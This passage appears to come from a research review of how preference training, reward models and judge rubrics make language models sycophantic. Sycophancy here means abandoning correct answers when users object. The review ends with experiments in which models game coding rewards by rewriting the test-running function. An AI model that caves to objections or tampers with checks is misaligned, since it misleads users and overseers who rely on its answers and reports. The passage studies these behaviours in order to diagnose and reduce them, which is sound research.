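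The ratio of the teachers' sizes, which the paper does not test as a predictor, fits the results at least as well as their capitulation rates do. Across all 16 combinations of teachers in the appendix, including the original one, the logarithm of the ratio of parameter counts gives an R² of about 0.82. The same calculation with capitulation rates gives about 0.77. With so few pairs, the difference means little, but the correlation can't establish that sycophancy, rather than something else that comes with size, passes from teacher to student.

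One candidate is the ability to follow instructions. Several of the objections are also commands, such as "Correct yourself immediately" and "Try again", and a student that has learned to prefer the more capable teacher may obey them more readily. That would still harm a user who is wrong, but it would be a different trait from a tendency to agree.

Some features of the design rule out simpler explanations:

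- The students started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same training settings, and the two teachers in each pair came from the same family. This limits differences in style but does not remove them.
- All 49 models in the paper answered the 1,000 test questions correctly before the objection. A student therefore can't score badly merely because it didn't know the answer. It could still be less sure of it, which the test does not measure.
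- Reversing the labels keeps the text identical, so the effect doesn't come from particular words or topics appearing in the data.

But reversing the labels also reverses every other difference between the models that wrote the responses. The student trained to prefer Qwen3-0.6B's responses scored 39.3% on the full MMLU test, compared with 57.7% for the student trained on the original labels. Part of the gap arose because 21% of its responses contained no readable answer within the 16-token limit. The user could also still sway it, and it changed its answer on 81.7% of the questions when the objection named a specific wrong answer. Its 0.6% capitulation rate may therefore reflect a habit of repeating its answer unless the user supplies another.

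The experiment also lacks a student whose chosen and rejected responses come from the same teacher. Geng and colleagues ran an equivalent control with their three-heading pairs and found that DPO alone did not change the number of headings. The experiment does not test whether its students change correct answers less readily than incorrect ones, which would distinguish capitulation from a general willingness to revise. With only one student per pair of teachers, the variation between training runs is unknown.

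A better-controlled experiment would use one model as both teachers, instructing it to give in to objections when writing one side of each pair and to stand firm when writing the other. The teachers would then be almost equal in size and ability, so a difference between the two students after swapping sides would be much better evidence that sycophancy itself transfers.

### The contrast between responses

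To test whether the students became sycophantic just by imitating Qwen3-32B, Blank and colleagues ran SFT on only the chosen responses from the full DPO dataset. Capitulation rose from 12.5% to 21.3%, compared with 31.6% for DPO. Imitation therefore accounts for less than half of the rise under DPO, even though SFT used a learning rate five times as high.

They also tried six other training objectives that contrast good responses with bad ones. The resulting students capitulated at rates between 32.4% and 44.5%, so the effect isn't specific to DPO. The top figure deserves little weight because that student gave no readable answer to nearly half of the objections. Several others had the same problem less often, but the students that nearly always gave a readable answer still capitulated much more than the SFT student.

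A test on Tülu 3 8B is a stronger check on the role of the data. In its original DPO stage, the model trained on preference pairs that a GPT judge selected, and its capitulation rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the researchers kept the prompts and the SFT checkpoint but replaced the responses with delta pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%. Training the same checkpoint on OLMo 3's full preference dataset gave a rate of 28.6%.

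This result shows that preference training does not by itself raise capitulation, and that how developers construct the pairs can determine whether capitulation rises or falls. The two Tülu datasets differ in who wrote the responses and in how the developers selected them, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The rise occurred only with objections that named no alternative answer. When the user proposed a particular wrong answer, the rate of giving in fell from 71.4% for the Tülu SFT checkpoint to 59.7% for the student trained on delta pairs. Blank and colleagues argue that the choice of objections does not affect their findings, since models rank in mostly the same order under both kinds. That may hold for comparisons between finished models, but here the choice determines whether the training appears harmful or helpful.

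### Searching for the guilty examples

If a small set of preference pairs caused OLMo 3 to capitulate, removing them should prevent it. Blank and colleagues first looked for pairs that openly encouraged the behaviour. Only 4% of the dataset has more than one turn. They searched these conversations for users correcting the model, which narrowed 10,000 conversations to 257, and an automated reader found that 11 of those concerned facts. In all 11, both responses did what the user asked and the chosen one was simply better.

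The labels might still have rewarded agreement in less obvious ways, for example by favouring responses that accept a false premise in the question. The researchers had another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, score how strongly each response in every pair endorsed the user's position, without telling it which one was chosen. On average, the chosen responses endorsed the user's position very slightly less than the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a claim, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time if the claim was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true.

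The labels favoured agreement when the user was right and correction when the user was wrong, yet OLMo 3 still learned to abandon correct answers when challenged. This is strong evidence against one of the most common explanations of sycophancy, at least for this stage of the model's training.

The researchers then tried a method that does not depend on recognisable wording. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, find suspect training pairs by comparing directions in a model's activations:

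1. They give the SFT and DPO checkpoints the same prompts and collect responses that differ in the behaviour of interest.
2. They feed both responses through the SFT checkpoint and subtract the average activations of the SFT response from those of the DPO response. Averaging these differences over many prompts gives the direction in which the behaviour changed.
3. For each preference pair, they subtract the activations of the rejected response from those of the chosen one. This approximates the direction in which the pair pushes the model.
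4. They rank the pairs by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely the two directions align, then remove the highest-ranked pairs and train again.

Blank and colleagues applied this to capitulation in OLMo 3. Removing as many as 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs failed to reduce it.

They also tried to concentrate the effect instead of removing it. Logit-linear selection scores each pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure would raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. If some delta pairs carry much more of the sycophantic signal than others, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs should produce a more sycophantic student than training on 25,000 random ones. The difference was less than 3 points with one group of training settings and zero with OLMo 3's own. On an older preference dataset, Tulu 2.5, the same selection made the student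 more sycophantic. The method can therefore find such pairs in some data, so its failure on the delta pairs is better evidence that none of them carry much more of the signal than others.

### A harmful behaviour that filtering did reduce

A failed removal can mean that no small set of examples is responsible, or that such a set exists and the search missed it. The original study by Xiao and Aranguri gives some reason to trust the method, because the method found a cause that further training confirmed.

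The researchers studied OLMo 2 7B, which learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". The SFT checkpoint almost never complied, while a baseline DPO run complied 7.63% of the time on 120 test prompts. The researchers ranked all 378,341 preference pairs, then repeated DPO after removing some of them or swapping their labels.

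| Change to the data | 3,000 pairs | 12,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove random pairs | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| Remove the highest-ranked pairs | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
| Swap labels in random pairs | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |
| Swap labels in the highest-ranked pairs | 6.38% | 6.33% | 1.66% |

Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, 8% of the dataset, reduced the behaviour by 63%, while removing the same number at random reduced it by 13%. Swapping the labels of the highest-ranked pairs reduced it by 78%, but swapping labels in random pairs also reduced it by 35%, so part of the effect came from the swapping itself. Removal is therefore clearer evidence of what causes the behaviour.

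The cause was concentrated in pairs whose labels openly rewarded the unwanted behaviour. In one of the top-ranked pairs, a user asked for a medieval insult aimed at a named person. The chosen response supplied it and the rejected one refused. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a shorter account of the study from the interpretability company involved, reports that all five of the highest-ranked pairs had this pattern and all five of the lowest-ranked had the opposite one.

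This success is an imperfect control for the search in OLMo 3, because the model, dataset, behaviour and method all differ. The formula printed in Blank and colleagues' paper takes the DPO response's activations from the DPO checkpoint, while Xiao and Aranguri take both sets of activations from the SFT checkpoint. Xiao and Aranguri tested both methods by adding the resulting direction to the SFT model's activations. Harmful compliance rose from almost nothing to 29% with their method and 19% with the other. The weaker direction still captured the behaviour, so the difference in method probably doesn't explain a complete failure.

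A better control would hide a few thousand openly sycophantic pairs in OLMo 3's own preference data. If the method found those pairs and removing them undid their effect, its failure to reduce the remaining capitulation would be much stronger evidence of how the signal behind it is distributed.

Results from other datasets leave it unclear how far to trust such filters. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that filtering SFT data for broad behaviours often did less than removing random examples. *Concept Influence* reports that, compared with a model trained on all of a conversation dataset, one trained on the "safest" 5% was less harmful and followed instructions just as well. But that filter discarded 95% of the data, so it could have worked even if the harmful influence was spread widely.

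### How a dataset can be the cause when no example is necessary

The amount of delta data gives another indication of whether the signal is diffuse. Blank and colleagues trained students on random subsets of the delta pairs:

| Delta pairs used | Capitulation rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| 125,000 | 38.1% |

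The rate rises with every addition, which fits a weak signal in a very large number of pairs. The whole set added 25.6 points, or about 2,800 of the 11,000 test answers (1,000 questions with 11 objections each). That is one changed answer for every 44 pairs. Removing any one pair, or replacing it with another from the same two teachers, would make no visible difference, but removing all of them returns the model to its SFT rate.

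These statements don't contradict each other, because testing whether an example is necessary means removing it alone and keeping the other 124,999, while testing whether the dataset is the cause means removing all of it. This is the same problem as with the two redundant causes, but with many thousands of small causes instead of two large ones. The property that matters belongs to the whole set, in which one model wrote all of the chosen responses and another wrote all of the rejected ones.

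Blank and colleagues conclude from the subsets that a developer could discard over 70% of OLMo 3's preference data without affecting capitulation. They base this on the student trained on 75,000 delta pairs, or 29% of the full dataset, which capitulated about as often as the released DPO checkpoint. But this student trained only on delta pairs, so its rate reflects two changes that offset each other. Removing the judged pairs and longer conversations raised the rate from 31.6% to 38.1%, and removing 50,000 delta pairs lowered it to 31.1%. Discarding 70% of the whole dataset at random would leave only about 37,500 delta pairs, and the researchers did not report that experiment.

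A cause spread across many examples can still be easy to remove if the developer knows where the data came from. Dropping the delta pairs and keeping only the judged ones cut capitulation from 31.6% to 21.1%, without identifying individual bad examples. For OLMo 2, Xiao and Aranguri found which of the 20 models behind the data had written an unusual share of the suspect responses, then dropped every pair involving the worst four. In the best version, harmful compliance fell from 7.63% to 1.17%, a larger reduction than any filter on individual pairs achieved. The method was imprecise, because those four models had written the chosen response in about a quarter of the pairs.

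Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, or having a judge select from a large pool of models. The second approach has better support, since judged pairs led to less capitulation in both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Choosing teachers with similar rates may not be enough. The Qwen3 14B and 4B teachers' capitulation rates differed by only 1.4 points, yet the student trained to prefer the 14B teacher's responses capitulated almost twice as often as the SFT checkpoint.

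### Two results for the same training stage

The rise that Blank and colleagues found seems to conflict with the checkpoint study by Yang and colleagues, in which OLMo 3's score on SycEval barely changed during DPO. Both tests measure how often a model abandons a correct answer after a user objects. But Blank and colleagues also used six objections that name a wrong answer, such as "But isn't the answer B?", and reported those results separately.

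| Test of capitulation | OLMo 3 after SFT | OLMo 3 after DPO | Tülu 3 after SFT | Tülu 3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection names no answer | 12.5% | 31.6% | 11.4% | 7.0% |
| Objection names a wrong answer | 97.5% | 96.7% | 71.4% | 61.2% |
| SycEval | 60.5% | 63.8% | 50.9% | 45.1% |

Capitulation falls in all three tests for Tülu 3. For OLMo 3, it rises sharply only when the user objects without naming an alternative. When the user named one, the SFT checkpoint already switched almost every time, so DPO could hardly raise the rate. A researcher who tested only objections that name an alternative would have concluded that DPO had no effect on OLMo 3's capitulation.

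SycEval's rebuttals are probably more like objections that name a wrong answer than bare objections, because many include an argument, and an argument for a wrong answer usually reveals that answer. If a model gives in to most of these rebuttals after SFT, a new tendency to give in to bare objections would have little effect on the overall score. Wording matters even among objections that name no answer. One never got either OLMo 3 checkpoint to change its answer, while the success rate of another rose from 10.3% to 59.5% during DPO.

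The questions and scoring also differ. Blank and colleagues gave every model the same easy multiple-choice questions and required a letter as the reply. Yang and colleagues asked open-ended mathematical and medical questions, let each model write a full response and had a language model judge whether it was correct. They challenged a checkpoint only on questions that the judge could classify, and counted capitulation only on those the checkpoint had answered correctly. If DPO enables a model to answer some harder questions correctly, those can add to the capitulation count only after DPO, and the model may be less sure of them. This could hide an improvement or exaggerate a decline, so it can't by itself explain why SycEval shows the smaller rise.

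OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint already gave up correct answers 97.5% of the time when the user named an alternative, so DPO did not create this tendency. DPO did make the model much more likely to give in to objections that name no alternative, and the retraining experiments trace most of this increase to the delta pairs. Reporting SycEval's results separately for each type of rebuttal would test this account. If it is right, the rise in sycophancy during DPO should be largest for simple disagreements that don't name an answer, and close to zero for rebuttals that argue for a specific one.

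## Editing the reward

Changing preference data alters the reward indirectly. Researchers can also edit the reward itself by subtracting a penalty for agreement, giving the reward model a different prompt or rewriting an automated judge's instructions. The prompts and the starting checkpoint can stay the same, so these edits are a fairly clean test of what the reward contributes. The results are easy to misread, though, because a reward can increase sycophancy that already existed, and a penalty can reduce sycophancy even if the reward did not cause it.

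### How a reward amplifies a behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward makes a model more sycophantic. They start from the usual objective of RLHF, in which the policy gains from higher reward but pays a cost for moving away from the starting model. The cost is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a prompt x, the policy that best balances the two is

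π(y) = π₀(y)e^(βr(y)) / Z

This has the same form as the result for DPO, with π₀ as the starting model and r(y) as the reward for response y. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is the reciprocal of DPO's β, so a larger β here means a larger change.

Training therefore reweights responses that the starting model already gives. Let A be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Then the change in the rate of agreement is

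change = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's responses, and it is positive if agreeing responses tend to get the larger weights. Now let p be the starting rate of agreement, m₁ the average of e^(βr) among agreeing responses and m₀ the average among correcting ones. The formula becomes

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, with Z = pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀

Suppose a model endorses a mistaken claim 30% of the time and receives a reward of 1 for each endorsement and 0 for each correction, with β equal to 1. Then m₁ is e, or about 2.72, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.52. The change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 / 1.52, or about 0.24, so the model ends up endorsing the claim 54% of the time.

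If the same model had started at 1%, it would have ended at about 2.7%. The reward multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.72 in both cases, but this adds 24 percentage points in the earlier case and less than 2 in this one. A model that never agreed would stay at zero, so in this idealised setting a reward can amplify sycophancy but can't create it.

Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that is sure of the facts, regardless of what the user believes, has little sycophancy to amplify because p(1 − p) is close to zero. The formula holds for any behaviour, including specification gaming, and may help explain why several of Khalifa and colleagues' models began to game the number puzzle only after SFT on data that included gamed examples.

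Practical algorithms make rare behaviours harder still to reinforce. One of the most common is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt and training compares each with the rest of its group. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) notes that, under its own reward against sycophancy, a group whose responses all score about the same contributes little to training. With four responses per group, a model that agrees 1% of the time produces no agreeing response in 96% of its groups, while a model that agrees 30% of the time produces both agreeing and non-agreeing responses in about 75% of its groups.

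In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers used GRPO, with four responses per group, to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with users, although the model had pushed back in a check on three examples. They attribute the tiny loss early in training to the model's resistance. This is weak evidence, because GRPO's loss starts near zero in any run, when the advantages within each group cancel out and the policy has not yet moved away from its reference copy.

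When optimisation is weak, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. When optimisation is strong, rare responses with very high rewards can reverse the direction. Suppose agreeing always earns 1, while 10% of corrections are excellent and earn 3, and the rest earn 0. The mean reward gap is then 0.7. From a starting rate of 30%, agreement rises to 34% under weak optimisation (β = 0.5) but falls to 7% under strong optimisation (β = 2). Two developers using the same reward model could therefore see sycophancy change in opposite directions because they optimise with different strengths.

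### From raters' choices to the reward

Like DPO, a reward model treats σ(r(y₁) − r(y₀)) as the probability that raters prefer y₁ to y₀. In the theory, only mixed pairs, with one agreeing and one correcting response, can create a gap between the two groups. Shapira and colleagues therefore define the raters' bias on a prompt as

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

where P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing response. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, the mean reward gap equals B. The gap of 1 in the worked example corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing response 73% of the time. If the reward model fits the choices imperfectly, the gap is still positive as long as B is large enough compared with the model's average error.

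B averages log-odds rather than wins, so it can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose 90% of the agreeing responses are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are obsequious and win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but B is about −0.09, so weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement. Audits of preference labels that count how often the more agreeable response wins can miss this effect.

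B can also be positive when raters don't take sides on an issue. They might favour the response that supports the user, whichever side the user is on. A developer who balanced the political views in the prompts could therefore still end up with a reward model that favours agreement.

These results assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and training that reaches its theoretical optimum. They show that raters' bias can produce sycophancy through the reward, but not that it is the usual cause. In OLMo 3's delta pairs, for example, no rater or judge compared the responses.

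### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

To prevent amplification, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every response that endorses a false belief. This multiplies the weight of agreeing responses by e^(−βλ), so the new rate of agreement is

pe^(−βλ)m₁ / (pe^(−βλ)m₁ + (1 − p)m₀)

For this to equal the starting rate p, e^(−βλ)m₁ must equal m₀. The smallest sufficient penalty is therefore

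λ* = (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the worked example, λ* is ln(2.72), which is 1. The corrected reward for agreeing is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for correcting, and the model returns to its original 30%.

| Agreement before training | After training, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 23% | 10% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 54% | 30% | 14% |
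| 50% | 73% | 50% | 27% |

The researchers prove that this policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model. The penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing response by the same amount, so the rankings within the agreeing and non-agreeing groups don't change. The model can therefore still learn to prefer a clear correction to a muddled one.

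The minimal penalty undoes what this stage of training adds but doesn't explain the starting rate of 30%, which might come from pretraining text, SFT examples or an earlier round of preference training. The calculation would be the same in each case.

A larger penalty reduces sycophancy below the starting rate, as the last column shows, but this result is even less informative about the cause. If the original reward had treated agreement and correction alike, it would not have contributed to sycophancy, yet a penalty of 1 would still have reduced agreement from 30% to 14%. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that reducing sycophancy is fairly easy for a developer who can detect it reliably, because the penalty targets the same behavior that the test measures.

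The size of the minimal penalty is better evidence. It is zero when the reward favours neither kind of response, and it grows with how much the reward favours agreement. A developer could train several copies of a model with increasing penalties and find the copy whose rate of agreement doesn't change during training. The penalty used for that copy would show how much the original reward favoured agreement.

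λ* differs from prompt to prompt, but a developer would probably use a single value for all of them, which would correct some prompts too much and others too little. The developer also needs to know which beliefs are false, since penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. The program that detects agreement also makes mistakes, especially when users only hint at their views, and training may favour responses that score well because of those mistakes.

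### Whether real reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used factual questions where the user had added a line such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and conversations where the user questioned the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then compared the average scores.

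Correcting responses scored higher on most prompts, but agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of them. This share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. Whether training on such a reward raises sycophancy overall depends on how large the score gaps are, and on whether agreement scores higher on questions where the starting model already wavers between agreeing and correcting.

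The percentage is approximate. The two instructions also produce responses in different styles, and the researchers did not control for length or for how positive the responses sounded, so the reward models may partly have been scoring an encouraging tone. Some prompts contain no false belief. In one template the user suggests the correct answer, and one example asks for the model's favourite colour.

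The researchers then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts what optimisation does. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The theory gives an exact formula for this as well:

change = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the one in question. With N at 4 in the worked example, the selected response agrees unless all four are corrections, which happens 24% of the time. The rate of agreement is therefore 76%. It would still be 76% if agreeing earned only 0.01 more than correcting, whereas training with β at 1 would then raise the rate only from 30% to 30.2%. Best-of-N selection uses only the ranking of responses, so it can reveal the direction of a reward's influence but not how strong that influence would be in training.

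On prompts with a positive gap, sycophancy rose as N increased, and on prompts with a negative gap it fell. This is partly expected, because the same reward model determined the gap and selected the responses. Still, the result shows that a gap measured on responses written for that purpose carries over to another model's ordinary responses. The experiment doesn't test whether biased raters caused the gap, because the researchers did not vary the labels.

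They also found that an SFT checkpoint became more sycophantic after further training with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. This fits the theory, but the comparison did not involve editing the reward. They did not train any model with their proposed correction, so it remains unknown whether a minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

### Penalising sycophancy with a probe

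Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a cruder penalty. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's activations, to distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic responses. The probe gives each response a score S, which is positive if the response looks sycophantic. The edited reward is R − λS, where R is the original reward. They set the weight λ so that, across 32 responses to the same prompt, the penalty typically varied three-quarters as much as the reward.

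Their main experiment used UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, to select responses from a separate language model, OpenChat-3.5. The user asked for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 judged whether the feedback was more positive than without the remark. The positivity gap is how often this happened when the user liked the poem minus how often it happened when the user disliked it, so it is zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion.

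The positivity gap grew with the number of responses when the original reward selected the best of up to 32, but shrank when the edited reward did.

The gap's growth under the original reward is better evidence about causes than its decrease under the edited reward. The language model and the poems stayed the same, so stronger selection by UltraRM must have widened the gap. The decrease shows only that the penalty outweighed UltraRM's own preference.

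The experiment has no control with an irrelevant penalty of the same size, but such a penalty probably couldn't explain the result. If S varied independently of R, subtracting it would weaken the original reward's influence on selection by about a fifth. The gap would still grow, but more slowly, so the probe must have measured something related to the user's taste.

Shapira and colleagues cite this experiment as support for penalising agreement. It supports penalties in general, but the size of this penalty depended on how much the reward varied, not on how strongly it favoured agreement. Papadatos and Freedman also did no reinforcement learning, and they warn that probes can be brittle. A model trained against the probe for many steps might find flattery that the probe doesn't recognise.

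### One reward model with two prompts

Sharma and colleagues edited a reward without changing any weights. They took the reward model used to train Claude 2 and added, before each conversation, a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful responses and the assistant agrees. They then used the ordinary and prompted versions to select from the same responses.

The ordinary version consistently selected more sycophantic responses. Even so, selecting with it produced less sycophancy than not selecting at all for two of the three kinds: answers that follow a user's suggestion and mimicry of a user's mistake. The third kind, biased feedback, became more common, as it did with UltraRM.

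Whether the ordinary reward promotes sycophancy therefore depends on the comparison. It produces more of all three kinds than a reward that values truth more, but it increases only one kind relative to the starting model. In the theory's terms, its preference for agreement was negative for suggested answers and mimicry, but not as negative as it could have been, so a better reward can reduce these two kinds further.

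The edit also isn't specific to sycophancy. A request for truthfulness might lead the reward model to favour longer explanations or more hedging. Sharma and colleagues did not compare the request with a neutral exchange of the same length.

In another experiment, they estimated the most a better reward could achieve. They instructed Claude 1.3 to be sycophantic and drew 4,096 responses to each of their 266 misconceptions. They then selected the best response using each of the two versions of the reward model and a hypothetical oracle that always prefers a truthful response. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected response was sycophantic about 75% of the time with the ordinary reward model and about 25% of the time with the oracle.

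The 50-point gap is due to the reward model, because both methods selected from the same responses. The remaining 25% is due to the policy. The oracle could only have chosen a sycophantic response if none of the 4,096 corrected the user, so the model's rate of correction for those misconceptions was close to zero. The researchers had deliberately made the model sycophantic, so neither figure describes normal use, but the 25% illustrates how editing the reward can fail when the problem is in the policy.

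### Changing an automated judge's rubric

Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from explicit rules or other models might avoid human raters' biases. But automated judges also need criteria, which can favour agreement without mentioning it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by training models against judges that differed only in their rubric, the written instructions for scoring a response.

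The researchers began with 3,602 names of values and groups of values, taken from a catalogue of those that AI models express in real conversations. A language model estimated how likely each was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. It then took the 200 with the highest estimates and predicted which response a judge devoted to each value would prefer in 20 test scenarios. The researchers chose 20 of the 50 values that most favoured the sycophantic response, covering a range of themes that included empathy, courtesy, mentorship and social harmony.

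Each value had two rubrics, an emphasised one with instructions for the judge to prioritise the value and a suppressed one with instructions to prioritise its opposite. For social harmony, the emphasised rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", while the suppressed rubric rewarded those that "make factual corrections even when they create social friction".

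The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct separately with each of the 40 rubrics, and once more with a neutral judge. They used GRPO with eight responses per prompt. The judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and they converted this score into a reward between 0 and 1. All 41 runs used the same pool of prompts and settings.

The table shows how much more often the models trained on emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately than those trained on suppressed ones.

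| Training steps | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

The gap was positive for all 20 values by step 250 and was still positive for all of them at step 1,000. Supportiveness had the largest final gap, at 5.98 points. The average gap was still growing when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show how large it would become.

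The researchers chose the values they predicted were most likely to cause sycophancy, so 2.95 points does not estimate the effect of a typical value. This doesn't undermine the comparison within each pair, where the rubric was the only planned difference. They based the choice on predicted preferences before training any models, so they weren't picking runs that happened to turn out sycophantic.

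Each rubric had only one training run. With about 3,300 test messages, the margin of error for each run is around 1.6 points, not counting variation between training runs, so a single gap of 3 points would be weak evidence. But if the rubrics had no effect and each gap were equally likely to be positive or negative, all 20 would be positive only about once in a million experiments.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random, and the gaps went in both directions. Emphasising "context-awareness", where the judge's rubric rewarded responses that fit the user's apparent worldview, increased inappropriate agreement. Emphasising "data responsibility", where the rubric rewarded correcting factual errors, reduced it. This control shows that the content of the rubric matters, because it rules out the possibility that emphasising any value, or something else about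 the procedure, makes a model more agreeable.

A weakness of the design is that many of the suppressed rubrics actively reward correction, which accounts for part of the gap between the emphasised and suppressed rubrics. The model trained with the neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, compared with an average of 39.88% for the emphasised rubrics and 36.93% for the suppressed ones. Emphasising a value added about 2 percentage points, and suppressing it removed about 1.

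These effects are small next to the neutral model's 38%. Going from the suppressed to the emphasised rubrics multiplied the odds of inappropriate agreement by only 1.13, compared with 2.72 in the worked example. Longer training or a more biased judge might have a larger effect. The experiment shows that a judge's rubric can be enough to raise sycophancy in a model that already has some. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct had already been through pretraining and assistant training, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the 38% came from either.

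### Raters who label their own prompts

A test that changes who rates the responses, without directly rewarding or penalising agreement, would reveal more about human raters. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may like a response that supports the user, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may prefer responses that match their own beliefs, which coincide with the user's when the rater and the user are the same person.

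The second reason leads to what the researchers call the author-coupling conjecture. If raters mostly favour their own beliefs, training on labels from the people who wrote the prompts should produce more sycophantic models than training on labels from independent raters. The researchers did not test this.

A good test would start with prompts that contain a mistaken belief and two responses to each. The people who wrote the prompts and a group of independent raters would separately label which response they prefer. A developer would then train one reward model on each set of labels, and use each model to train a policy from the same checkpoint. In a hypothetical worked example, the writers choose the agreeing response 73% of the time and the independent raters 60%. The policy trained with the writers' labels would then agree with 54% of mistaken claims, and the policy trained with the raters'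 labels with 39%.

Under most rival explanations, the two policies should not differ. They would have the same pretraining, SFT and responses in their preference data, so a trait passed on by the models that wrote those responses should affect both equally. Changing the raters also doesn't target the behaviour being tested, as a penalty would. A clear difference would therefore be strong evidence that raters' own beliefs contribute to sycophancy.

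If the two policies were equally sycophantic, raters could still be responsible. Independent raters might like supportive answers just as much as authors do, or share their misconceptions. Separating authors from raters does little when neither knows the right answer. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, crowd-workers struggled with the harder misconceptions even though they were not the users who held them, and they could not check facts online.

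Existing data only hint that people reward sycophancy more when they judge responses to their own prompts. Of the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, Chatbot Arena, where voters write the prompts themselves, showed the strongest preference for mistaken agreement on moral and interpersonal matters. But the datasets also differ in other ways. The user ratings that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's reward in 2025 also came from the people who wrote the prompts, but that update changed several other things.

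## Closing the exploit in the training environment

Developers often respond to gaming by fixing the environment, for example by removing the model's access to the tests or deleting a leaked solution. Such a fix also works as an experiment, and what it tests depends on when the exploit is closed. Closing it before training tests whether the tendency to game forms at all. Closing it midway through training tests whether an existing tendency persists or moves to another exploit. Closing it only at test time, when the weights no longer change, tests whether the model gamed only because the exploit was available or still tends to game without it.

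These experiments bear on a dispute that *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes. One view is that reinforcement learning tolerates imperfect graders and any gaming comes from the base model. The other is that reinforcement learning amplifies gaming.

| Explanation of gaming | Exploit closed before training, then open at test | Exploit closed midway | Exploit closed only at test |
|---|---|---|---|
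| Mere opportunity, with no lasting tendency | The model games at once | Gaming stops at once, and resumes at once if the exploit reopens | The model solves tasks as well as one trained without the exploit |
| Reward for an open exploit in training | The model rarely games | Gaming fades as it stops paying | The model keeps trying to game |
| Misspecified reward | The model has learned some other way to score without doing the task | Gaming moves to another exploit | The model looks for other ways to score |
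| Earlier exposure to gaming | The model still games | Gaming fades but returns quickly if the exploit reopens | The model keeps trying, even if its reinforcement learning had no exploits |
| Tasks too hard to solve honestly | The model games the tasks it can't solve | Gaming fades only on tasks it can solve | The model tries mainly on hard tasks |
| Instructions that seem to permit it | The model games if the wording seems to allow it | Gaming returns with the exploit if the wording stays the same | The model tries until someone tells it not to |

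Most of the explanations predict that a model will keep attempting an exploit if researchers close it only at test time. That experiment can rule out the explanation that the model uses the exploit merely because it is available, but it does little to distinguish the other explanations from each other.

### Closing it before training

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A solution earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. In only one of the two conditions, the model could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although nothing in the prompt encouraged this. Both conditions used the same training algorithm (GRPO).

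The researchers then tested every model, including those trained without the exploit, measuring gaming with the exploit open and honest ability with it closed.

| Model | Exploit during training | Gaming, tested with the exploit open | Problems solved, tested with it closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Open | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Closed | 2.5% | 15.2% |
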